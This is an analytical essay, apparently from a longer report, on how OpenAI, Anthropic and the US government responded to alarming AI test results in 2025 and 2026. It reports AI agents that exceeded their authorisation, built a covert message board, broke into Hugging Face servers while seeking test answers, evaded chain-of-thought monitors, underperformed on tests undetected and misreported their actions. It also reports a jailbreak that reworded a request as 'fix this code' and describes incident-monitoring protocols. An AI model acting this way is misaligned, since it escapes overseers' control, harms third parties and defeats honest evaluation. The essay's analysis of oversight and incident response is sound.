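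OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes arrangements for METR, Apollo Research and two other groups to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Closer access should make it harder for a company to show assessors only the favourable evidence, though it may also expose the assessors to the pressures that internal teams face.

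Access also doesn't give an assessor the power to stop anything. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify what the company must do if a reviewer disagrees with its conclusions. Even if METR had judged the risk to be high, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have decided whether to continue.

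## What AI developers did when tests raised an alarm

OpenAI and Anthropic have each had to decide several times how to respond to their own alarming findings. Until the summer of 2026, the responses they made public were mostly changes to how they released a model. They began pausing training only after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems that July.

### Limits on releases before July 2026

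In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a fairly convincing page of text, and released only its smallest version. The researchers feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam or impersonate others. OpenAI had no safety framework then and described the decision as partly an experiment in how to release such models. It published larger versions in May and August. In November it released the full model and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

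Critics of AI companies have cited GPT-2 as a false alarm ever since. The evidence for that is better than usual, because OpenAI eventually released the version it had withheld and the harm it feared did not follow. But by then other researchers had built a comparable model, so withholding GPT-2 longer would have protected few people. Later models did make spam and fake articles cheap to produce, so OpenAI may have been right about the harm but expected it too early.

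Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In one of its studies, people who used the model to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not concluded that the model crossed its capability threshold, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added filters that block a narrow range of dangerous requests, and tightened its security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These measures took engineering work, and the filters sometimes blocked harmless questions, but Anthropic could still sell the model to the public.

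Anthropic made a more expensive decision in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to selected organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in important software. No attack using the model had prompted this. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic released a safer version in June. Sceptics suspected that the restriction was advertising, but it left Anthropic without general sales of its most capable system for about two months.

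### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a dangerous capability evaluation that measures whether a model can exploit software flaws, and the agents were trying to find the test's answers. OpenAI had given the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have because it wanted to see what the models could do. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity.

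OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign to May 12, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but their notes grew into a shared message board. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found that agents had reached the internet without permission.

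On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage in a system that OpenAI's researchers shared. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, and its security team repaired and rebuilt the system. The work happened to erase the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. By July 8 the agents had created another board, and on July 11 they were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

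Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Fortune, 2026). On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation. It linked the break-in to its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

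The late May sighting came about six weeks before the break-in, the June alert two weeks before, and the July 5 incident six days before. Each warning failed at a different step between detection and action. In May, an internal team detected the problem, but the information did not reach the leaders who later needed it. In June, the alert reached people who could have stopped the evaluation, but they chose not to. In July, the security team responded quickly but repaired the system as they would after any other security failure, when the larger danger was the agents' behavior. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI came to see the breach as a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended) as much as a failure of security.

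OpenAI could also have seen the break-in coming from what the agents wrote. Some described the activity as unauthorised in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working on a task. OpenAI had software that could flag misbehaviour in this reasoning, but it used the software mainly on training runs and internal coding work, not on these evaluations. It later estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring for the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

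OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ in how much blame it accepts. In the summary, it says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it says that they "could have". Only the first wording admits a mistake, since the second is compatible with everyone having acted reasonably on what they knew.

Hindsight makes it difficult to choose between the two wordings. If the on-call staff had investigated 50 similar alerts that spring and found them all harmless, the one on June 27 would not have stood out. But stopping an evaluation was inexpensive. Suppose a day's interruption would have cost $200,000, an invented figure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at between $4 million and $15 million. If a serious breach would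 have cost $10 million, stopping for a day was justified at any probability of a breach above 2%, and counting the damage to Hugging Face would lower that threshold further. The staff could therefore have justified stopping without thinking a serious breach likely, so "should have" seems the fairer wording for June.

The delay also gave the problem time to get worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The delay resembles the incubation period Turner found before other disasters, but it lasted two months instead of years.

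### The first pause and the release of Astra

After July 19, OpenAI responded much more strongly. It stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never paused any part of its AI development over safety until then.

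OpenAI has given different impressions of why it paused training. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and pointed to the cyber capability of its unreleased Astra model. But on July 30, chief executive Sam Altman said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The company announced its concerns about Astra a week later, citing evaluations from the previous few days. The breach therefore prompted the first pause, though Astra gave OpenAI a reason to keep some of the restrictions.

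OpenAI decided on the night of August 6 that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. The next day it announced a pause on any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. OpenAI responded much faster than it had in May or June.

OpenAI resumed smaller training runs under the new controls but kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. It estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

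In June, the on-call staff could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that it was safe to continue. The rule also causes little disruption, since a mistaken pause may last only until someone resolves the alert. It could still fail if frequent false alerts cause alarm fatigue.

On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. OpenAI's experts had found that Astra could find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. Astra also scored 100% on a test of writing attacks that exploit known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI made a second test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6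 Sol.

The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried eight times would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needed other defences, such as software that detects misuse. OpenAI also initially restricted Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

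OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. It gave Astra and Sol some of ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulation, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But Astra might have recognised that it was being tested, which Li and colleagues found recent models can often do.

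OpenAI released Astra on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, discloses that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When told to evade the monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded, and it could underperform on tests without being caught. These results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. Overall, OpenAI found that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Fewer flags could mean that Astra behaved better, but a model that is harder to monitor could also draw fewer flags while behaving just as badly.

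OpenAI accepted that the model was dangerous but released it because it judged that its safeguards were strong enough, even though it knew that one of its checks on the model's behaviour had become less reliable.

### A second pause and a cancelled release

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models again. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the incidents. In one, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. In the other, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which evaluates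 AI systems, said separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to another incident, in which a research model gained limited internet access in September. Both accounts could be right, since more than one incident may have led to the pause. The response came soon after the disclosure but weeks or months after the summer incidents. OpenAI resumed training about four weeks later.

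On September 28, three days into the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within the scope of its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model did not check back for further directions when it went beyond users' requests.

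This is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product because of a test result. No outside victim had complained about the model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The comparison with the previous model was simple, which helped. A rule that a new model may not behave worse than the last one stops standards from slipping between versions, as NASA's standards slipped before the Challenger disaster. But the rule can't show whether the last model was safe enough.

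Cancelling the model was also a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than abandoning the technology would have been. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers had to wait weeks longer for an improved model. Beaumont's article calls the decision a delay, and Ray's says OpenAI shelved the model. OpenAI cancelled that version, but "delay" is also a reasonable description of what it meant for customers.

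### Anthropic's two slowdowns

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and stopped developing new product features. Researchers who normally worked on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) also worked on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

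Anthropic's slowdown would end only when its teams met certain criteria, whereas a fixed two-week pause could end before the problem was solved. The weakness is that Anthropic wrote the criteria and decided when its teams had met them. OpenAI kept similar discretion when it promised in September to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

The second slowdown became public on November 30, when Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment before training began. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model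 pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. But one commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. In that case, a delay in pretraining would set Anthropic back much less.

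Others replied that the staff transfers also required a sacrifice, and that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The transfers make the announcement more credible, but they don't show when pretraining would otherwise have begun. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's training plans and computing records could check this. Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with evaluators who have access similar to employees', but he did not say they had verified the delay.

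Amodei's argument for pacing also limits how far Anthropic will slow down. He thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He hopes that if one company adopts careful practices, others will copy them. A six-week delay fits this strategy because it gives rivals an example to follow without letting them get far ahead.

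### Staff who wanted to go further

Some employees had already asked for stronger action. After the incidents that summer, more than 1,100 staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so employees of those two companies were hardly defying their leaders by signing.

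*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on November 24, reported more serious dissent. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Those models were far more capable than the public ones and had been difficult to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the companies could solve these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models inside the companies.

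OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. The Hugging Face breach supports Anthropic's point about internal models, because an internal research model was mainly responsible for it. Restricting a release protects the public from customers who misuse a model, but does little about a model that causes harm while its developer is training or testing it.

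These employees know more about unreleased models than almost anyone else, but readers can't tell from a news report what share of their colleagues agree. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to journalists. The employees' motives are easier to assess than a company's, since many of them would lose money if their employer stopped training models. Outsiders should take their warnings seriously, on the theory that people are more believable when they speak against their own interests.

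Amodei's essay appeared six days after the Axios report. Staff pressure may have contributed to the delay, but the order of publication doesn't establish that it did, because Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining in November and could have decided on the delay before the report came out.

### The record in one table

| Date | Signal | Who raised it | Time to action | Cost of acting | Action taken |
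|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2019 | GPT-2 wrote convincing text | OpenAI's researchers | Before release | Nine months' wait for the full model | Staged release |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help with biological weapons | Anthropic's testers | Before release | Extra safeguards and some needless refusals | Release with stronger safeguards |
| Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview was highly capable at cyberattacks | Anthropic's testers | Before release | About two months without general sales, and a $100 million programme | Access for selected organisations |
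| Late May 2026 | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team | About eight weeks | Interrupting tests or training | No known action before July |
| June 27 | Suspicious agent activity | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 22 days | Interrupting an evaluation | Evaluation continued |
| July 4 | Agents caused an outage | OpenAI's security team | One day | Repairs | System rebuilt, evaluations resumed |
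| July 2026 | Claude took unauthorised actions in tests | Anthropic | By September 1 | About 150 engineers and some new features | Some training paused |
| July 19 | Unusual activity after the Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Same day | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, plus an investigation | Evaluation stopped, then training paused |
| Aug 6 | Astra might have Critical cyber capability | OpenAI's evaluators and experts | One day | Weeks of delay to some work, and more monitoring | Some work paused, release on September 3 |
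| Sept 25 | Agents exceeded their instructions | OpenAI, with a separate report by Transluce | Hours after disclosure | About four weeks of training | Second training pause |
| Sept 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its tasks and misreported its actions | OpenAI's safety researchers | Before the October launch | A planned release | Release cancelled |
| Nov 2026 | No incident, but safeguards fell short of a new standard | Anthropic's leaders | Before training | At least six weeks, and more than 100 staff moved | Pretraining delayed |

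The times for the May and June signals run until July 19, when OpenAI began to stop the evaluation. The other times are less comparable because companies often do not disclose when they first saw a worrying result. For example, OpenAI's researchers may have worried about GPT-6.1 Astra for a day or a month before the cancellation.

### What the table says about the five predictions

Developers show little sign of a cry-wolf effect. OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence about Astra seven years after GPT-2, and Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, went on to lead the company that restricted Mythos Preview. But people who give a warning that proves false may react differently from people who receive it, and GPT-2 gave sceptics a reason to doubt later announcements. The June alert would be a better test, because the on-call staff may have grown used to harmless alerts. For outsiders to check this,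 OpenAI would have to publish how many alerts the staff had received and how many were false.

The role of the person who raised the alarm seems to have mattered. OpenAI acted when evaluators and safety researchers reported formal test results before a release, but an internal team's observation in May did not reach the leaders who needed it. This resembles the deaf effect experiments, in which people gave more weight to warnings from someone whose job was to report problems. However, the formal results also arrived when executives already expected to make a decision about an upcoming release, so the difference could come from the timing as much as from who reported the problem.

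OpenAI's early decisions are consistent with people treating harmless outcomes as evidence of safety. When the staff let the evaluation continue, the agents had been communicating for weeks without causing any known outside damage. But OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, and the leaders who handled the July 5 incident could not have been reassured by a near miss they did not know about. After the breach, the company treated even minor incidents as signs of vulnerability, and paused training after agents collected public information from government websites. This is the more cautious response to near misses that Tinsley and colleagues described.

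The record only partly supports the prediction that people act sooner when an action imposes little burden, is reversible and has been specified in advance. Anthropic quickly added safeguards to Opus 4, and OpenAI applied new controls to Astra within a day of deciding that it might have reached a written threshold. Most pauses were also temporary. But OpenAI's staff did not interrupt the June evaluation, although doing so would have imposed little burden and been easy to reverse. As at Armero, nobody had clearly specified the response, and the small burden was not enough to make people act. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

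The developers may have demanded more proof because the burden of precautions would fall on them. In June, OpenAI did not stop, when stopping would have hurt its own business and much of the harm from continuing fell on Hugging Face. In August, it restricted work on its own product because it could not rule out a danger. By then it probably expected to bear more of the loss itself, since another breach would have damaged its reputation and invited lawsuits. The standard of proof also seems to have depended on the size of the response. Weak evidence was enough for more monitoring or a few weeks' delay, but no evidence in the table led a developer to give up a capability permanently.

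Competition may explain why the pauses stayed short. Fortune describes the two companies as competing to show concern about safety without slowing so much that customers leave for a more capable rival. The cost-loss rule would predict this if a company expects its competitors to continue. One developer's pause can also reduce the business another would lose by pausing, though both companies may have slowed down simply because they had incidents that summer.

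### Warnings working, or action only after harm

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the August pause as a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argues that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether a company chooses to or has to. On this view, the system worked better over time. OpenAI's framework identified a dangerous level of capability before any model reached it, its evaluators reported that Astra might have reached it, and the company delayed work and strengthened safeguards before releasing the model. OpenAI then cancelled a later version because of poor test results, and Anthropic delayed training without waiting for an incident.

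The less favourable reading is that a harmful event may have been necessary before ordinary test results could stop a training run or cancel a product. After the warnings in May and June, OpenAI continued testing until its agents had broken into another company, and Altman said he felt this breach "viscerally" in a way he had not felt earlier ones. The second training pause also followed incidents. Even the later decisions that did not directly follow an incident came after the Hugging Face breach had made staff, politicians and the public pay more attention to the danger.

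Each reading fits part of the record, and the dates help show which part. The restrictions on GPT-2, Opus 4 and Mythos Preview came before any known serious harm from those models, so developers do not always wait for harm. However, these decisions all concerned releases. The table contains no pause in training before July 2026, and Forlini confirms that OpenAI had never paused training over safety before then. The evidence therefore suggests that tests could already change how companies released models, but that it took harm to make them slow internal development.

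One reason may be that developers had assumed that danger began at release. Their frameworks and reviews focused on what customers could do with a model, while researchers could test an internal model with fewer safeguards. The breach showed this assumption was wrong. If this explanation is right, the companies learned something general from the breach, and their later willingness to pause could last. If executives were mainly reacting to the shock and bad publicity, their caution may fade after a few quiet months, as the near-miss experiments would predict.

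The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's November delay are some evidence of lasting change, since neither decision followed an incident involving the model itself. But both came within five months of the breach. Stronger evidence would be a costly delay based on an evaluation alone, after a year without a serious incident and while a rival was about to release a better model.

Departures of safety staff could also make future warnings less effective, because a company can lose informal knowledge of earlier warnings when experienced people leave. That loss matters when an internal team's observation has already failed to reach the right people once. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had recently lost several senior people, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams there. People leave jobs for many reasons,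 and their successors may be just as willing to object. Saachi Jain, who held Heidecke's former post by September, publicly defended the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The alarms that outsiders never hear about

The table can't be used to estimate how often developers respond to warnings, because nobody outside the companies knows what is missing from it. A company has good reasons to announce a precaution but few to announce a warning it ignored. In an invented example, developers receive 20 serious warnings and act on 10. If they disclose nine of the warnings they acted on and two of those they ignored, the public sees a response rate of 82% (nine of 11) when the true rate is 50%.

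The most informative cases are also unusual. OpenAI's missed signals became public because its agents harmed another company, which disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Even then, the account changed as OpenAI investigated. In August, Forlini, relying on a talk by OpenAI staff, described the message board as unknown to the company's employees. Three weeks after that talk, OpenAI reported that an internal team had seen an agent using the board in late May. If the agents had stopped before reaching Hugging Face, outsiders might never have learned of the earlier warnings.

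The record can also be biased in the other direction, because it omits responsible decisions that no journalist discovers and no executive describes. A developer may delay a model or cancel a training run for safety reasons and say nothing, because it doesn't want rivals to know its plans. OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after The Wall Street Journal reported it, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay only after it had begun.

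OpenAI has introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models, and had published six other reports before the September incidents. Such reports would be more useful for judging how developers respond if they also covered warnings that led to no action, and stated when the first signal appeared, who received it, and why the developer continued. Outside evaluators could check a sample of the reports against the company's internal alerts. Without that check, a developer that finds and reports many problems could look less careful than one that monitors its models poorly and has little to disclose.

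## How governments have responded to alarming findings

On June 12, 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. A developer can usually decide how to respond to a warning, but in this case the government decided for Anthropic. No government had used such controls on an AI model before. Both products ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations for defensive work.

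### From a phone call to a shutdown

Officials were uneasy before the release. In *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026), the White House says the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the organisation without any such threat. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes for the US government, was already pushing for emergency controls.

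Amazon's researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. The government learned of the finding during a call about something else. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and Herrera and Nolan describe what happened next.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the jailbreak to White House officials, who send him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He tells Bessent the same day. |
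| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call senior officials. |
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, by an official's account. |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by an Anthropic source's account. |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the Commerce Department's order. |
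| Friday, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone. |

The order barred foreign nationals, including those living in the US and those working at Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday morning. If the official is right, Anthropic had hours to respond and chose not to. The Anthropic source said the 1 p.m. call was the first sign of a national security concern, and that it came without details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier calls were about the jailbreak but nobody said the government considered it a threat to national security. Digital Today reports that the NSA reviewed Amazon's findings before the order, that the administration judged the evidence sufficient, and that Bessent told Dario Amodei he was making the wrong decision.

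### What Amazon had found

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, to review Amazon's paper. She describes the paper's experiment in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and added new code containing flaws they had planted. Fable refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

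Moussouris argued that this was ordinary defensive work, since people who protect software need to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. But a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that an attacker could make the same request to learn where the flaws are.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the finding. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models that Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find the same flaws.

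These tests are good evidence that the material Amazon obtained was not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because less capable models could also find the flaws. An attacker might ask Fable to fix code with a flaw that only a model of its ability could spot. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but a trial on difficult, undiscovered flaws would have tested this more directly.

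Officials were more worried about the capabilities that the safeguards were holding back. One told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic and the officials could therefore agree on what Fable had done and still disagree about the danger, because Anthropic judged the jailbreak only by what it had already let through, while officials were concerned about what else it might.

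They also disagreed about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking called the company "overly confident" and said there would have been no order if it had fixed the problem or paused access. Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix it, which a source close to Anthropic denied. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases. It added that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AISI had found a jailbreak of Fable within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. Officials therefore had some reason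 to doubt Anthropic's confidence.

### Amazon as a messenger

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and sold access to its models. Taking Fable off the market would hurt Amazon too, which made its warning more credible. But Amazon also develops its own models (METR lists it among the companies with a published safety framework), so it could gain from a rival's trouble.

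Sabotage is an unlikely motive because Amazon would have been damaging an investment worth billions to hold back a competitor for a few weeks. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including other labs' models. This sounds more like general concern than an attack on Anthropic, though the government then acted against only one company.

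It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, officials had given Amazon the job, and the deaf effect experiments suggest that this would make them take its warning more seriously.

However, trusting Amazon's honesty was enough only to accept that the jailbreak worked, which nobody disputed. Even a trustworthy source can misjudge the severity of a real finding, and determining how much harm the jailbreak made possible required a comparison with other models.

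The calls from other companies are also hard to interpret. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies had jailbroken Fable, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. In the earlier example, one alarm from a fairly good test raised the probability of danger from 5% to 30%. Six independent alarms would raise it above 99.9%, but six people describing the same alarm would leave it at 30%. Officials needed to ask each company what its own staff had tested.

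Officials' opinion of the people arguing the other side also mattered. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and, in a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), said that Anthropic was not paying her. The administration viewed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Her politics have no bearing on whether a request to fix code is dangerous. A better reason for caution is that Anthropic chose her, and may have done so because it expected her to agree. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls, but Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter shows how much they valued the models but is weak evidence about the finding.

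In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a lobbying strategy based on "fear-mongering". After April 2026, officials accepted the company's warning that Mythos was dangerous, but in June they rejected its assurance that Fable was safe. Anthropic lost sales by restricting Mythos and gained them by keeping Fable available, so officials had some reason to trust its warning more than its assurance. A less charitable explanation is that they disliked the company, which was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military use of its models. Sacks denied that this dispute played any part.

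### False alarm or justified precaution

Fable's safeguards did have the gap described in the warning. But on the published evidence, the warning of unusual danger was a false alarm, because anyone could get the same results from weaker models. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

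A precaution can be justified even if the alarm proves false. Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the models offline cost $30 million a day and that a serious attack using the jailbreak would cost $10 billion. One day offline would be worthwhile if it removed more than a 0.3% risk of such an attack, and 18 days if they removed more than a 5.4% risk. On Friday afternoon, officials had an NSA review and a developer was disputing the severity, so a weekend pause would have been defensible. Amazon's prompts could have been run on other models during that time.

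The government's response over the next two weeks is harder to defend. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing. Its technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic needed some of that time to build a new safeguard, so not all of the delay was due to indecision. Still, the swine flu programme went wrong in a similar way, by continuing after the evidence had changed.

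The order was also poorly suited to the danger. An American criminal could type "fix this code" as easily as a foreign one, and some of the Anthropic employees who might have fixed the problem were foreign nationals.

Officials may have had other evidence. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. That would better explain why the order was aimed at foreigners. But Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak, and the administration has published no evidence of it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau that issued the order, told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed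 there had been no interagency review, because the law did not require one.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic lost 18 days of sales from its best models while preparing to list its shares. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought a lasting restriction would be bad for American technology companies in general (Axios, *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, 2026). Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. A British MP said hospitals and researchers in the UK had been using Fable, and French politicians called for AI systems that no other country could switch off. Defenders who had been using Mythos to find flaws in important software also lost access to it.

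One drawback remained after the controls ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. It stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and these then go to a less capable model. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make Fable worse for defenders.

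Suppose, using invented figures, that programmers send Fable 10 million requests a day and the new classifier raises the share wrongly flagged from 1% to 2%. It would then interrupt another 100,000 harmless requests a day. Attackers it blocks can get the same help from at least eight other models, so even a small number of interruptions may outweigh the benefit. The classifier would be more valuable if the technique also worked on flaws that only Fable could find.

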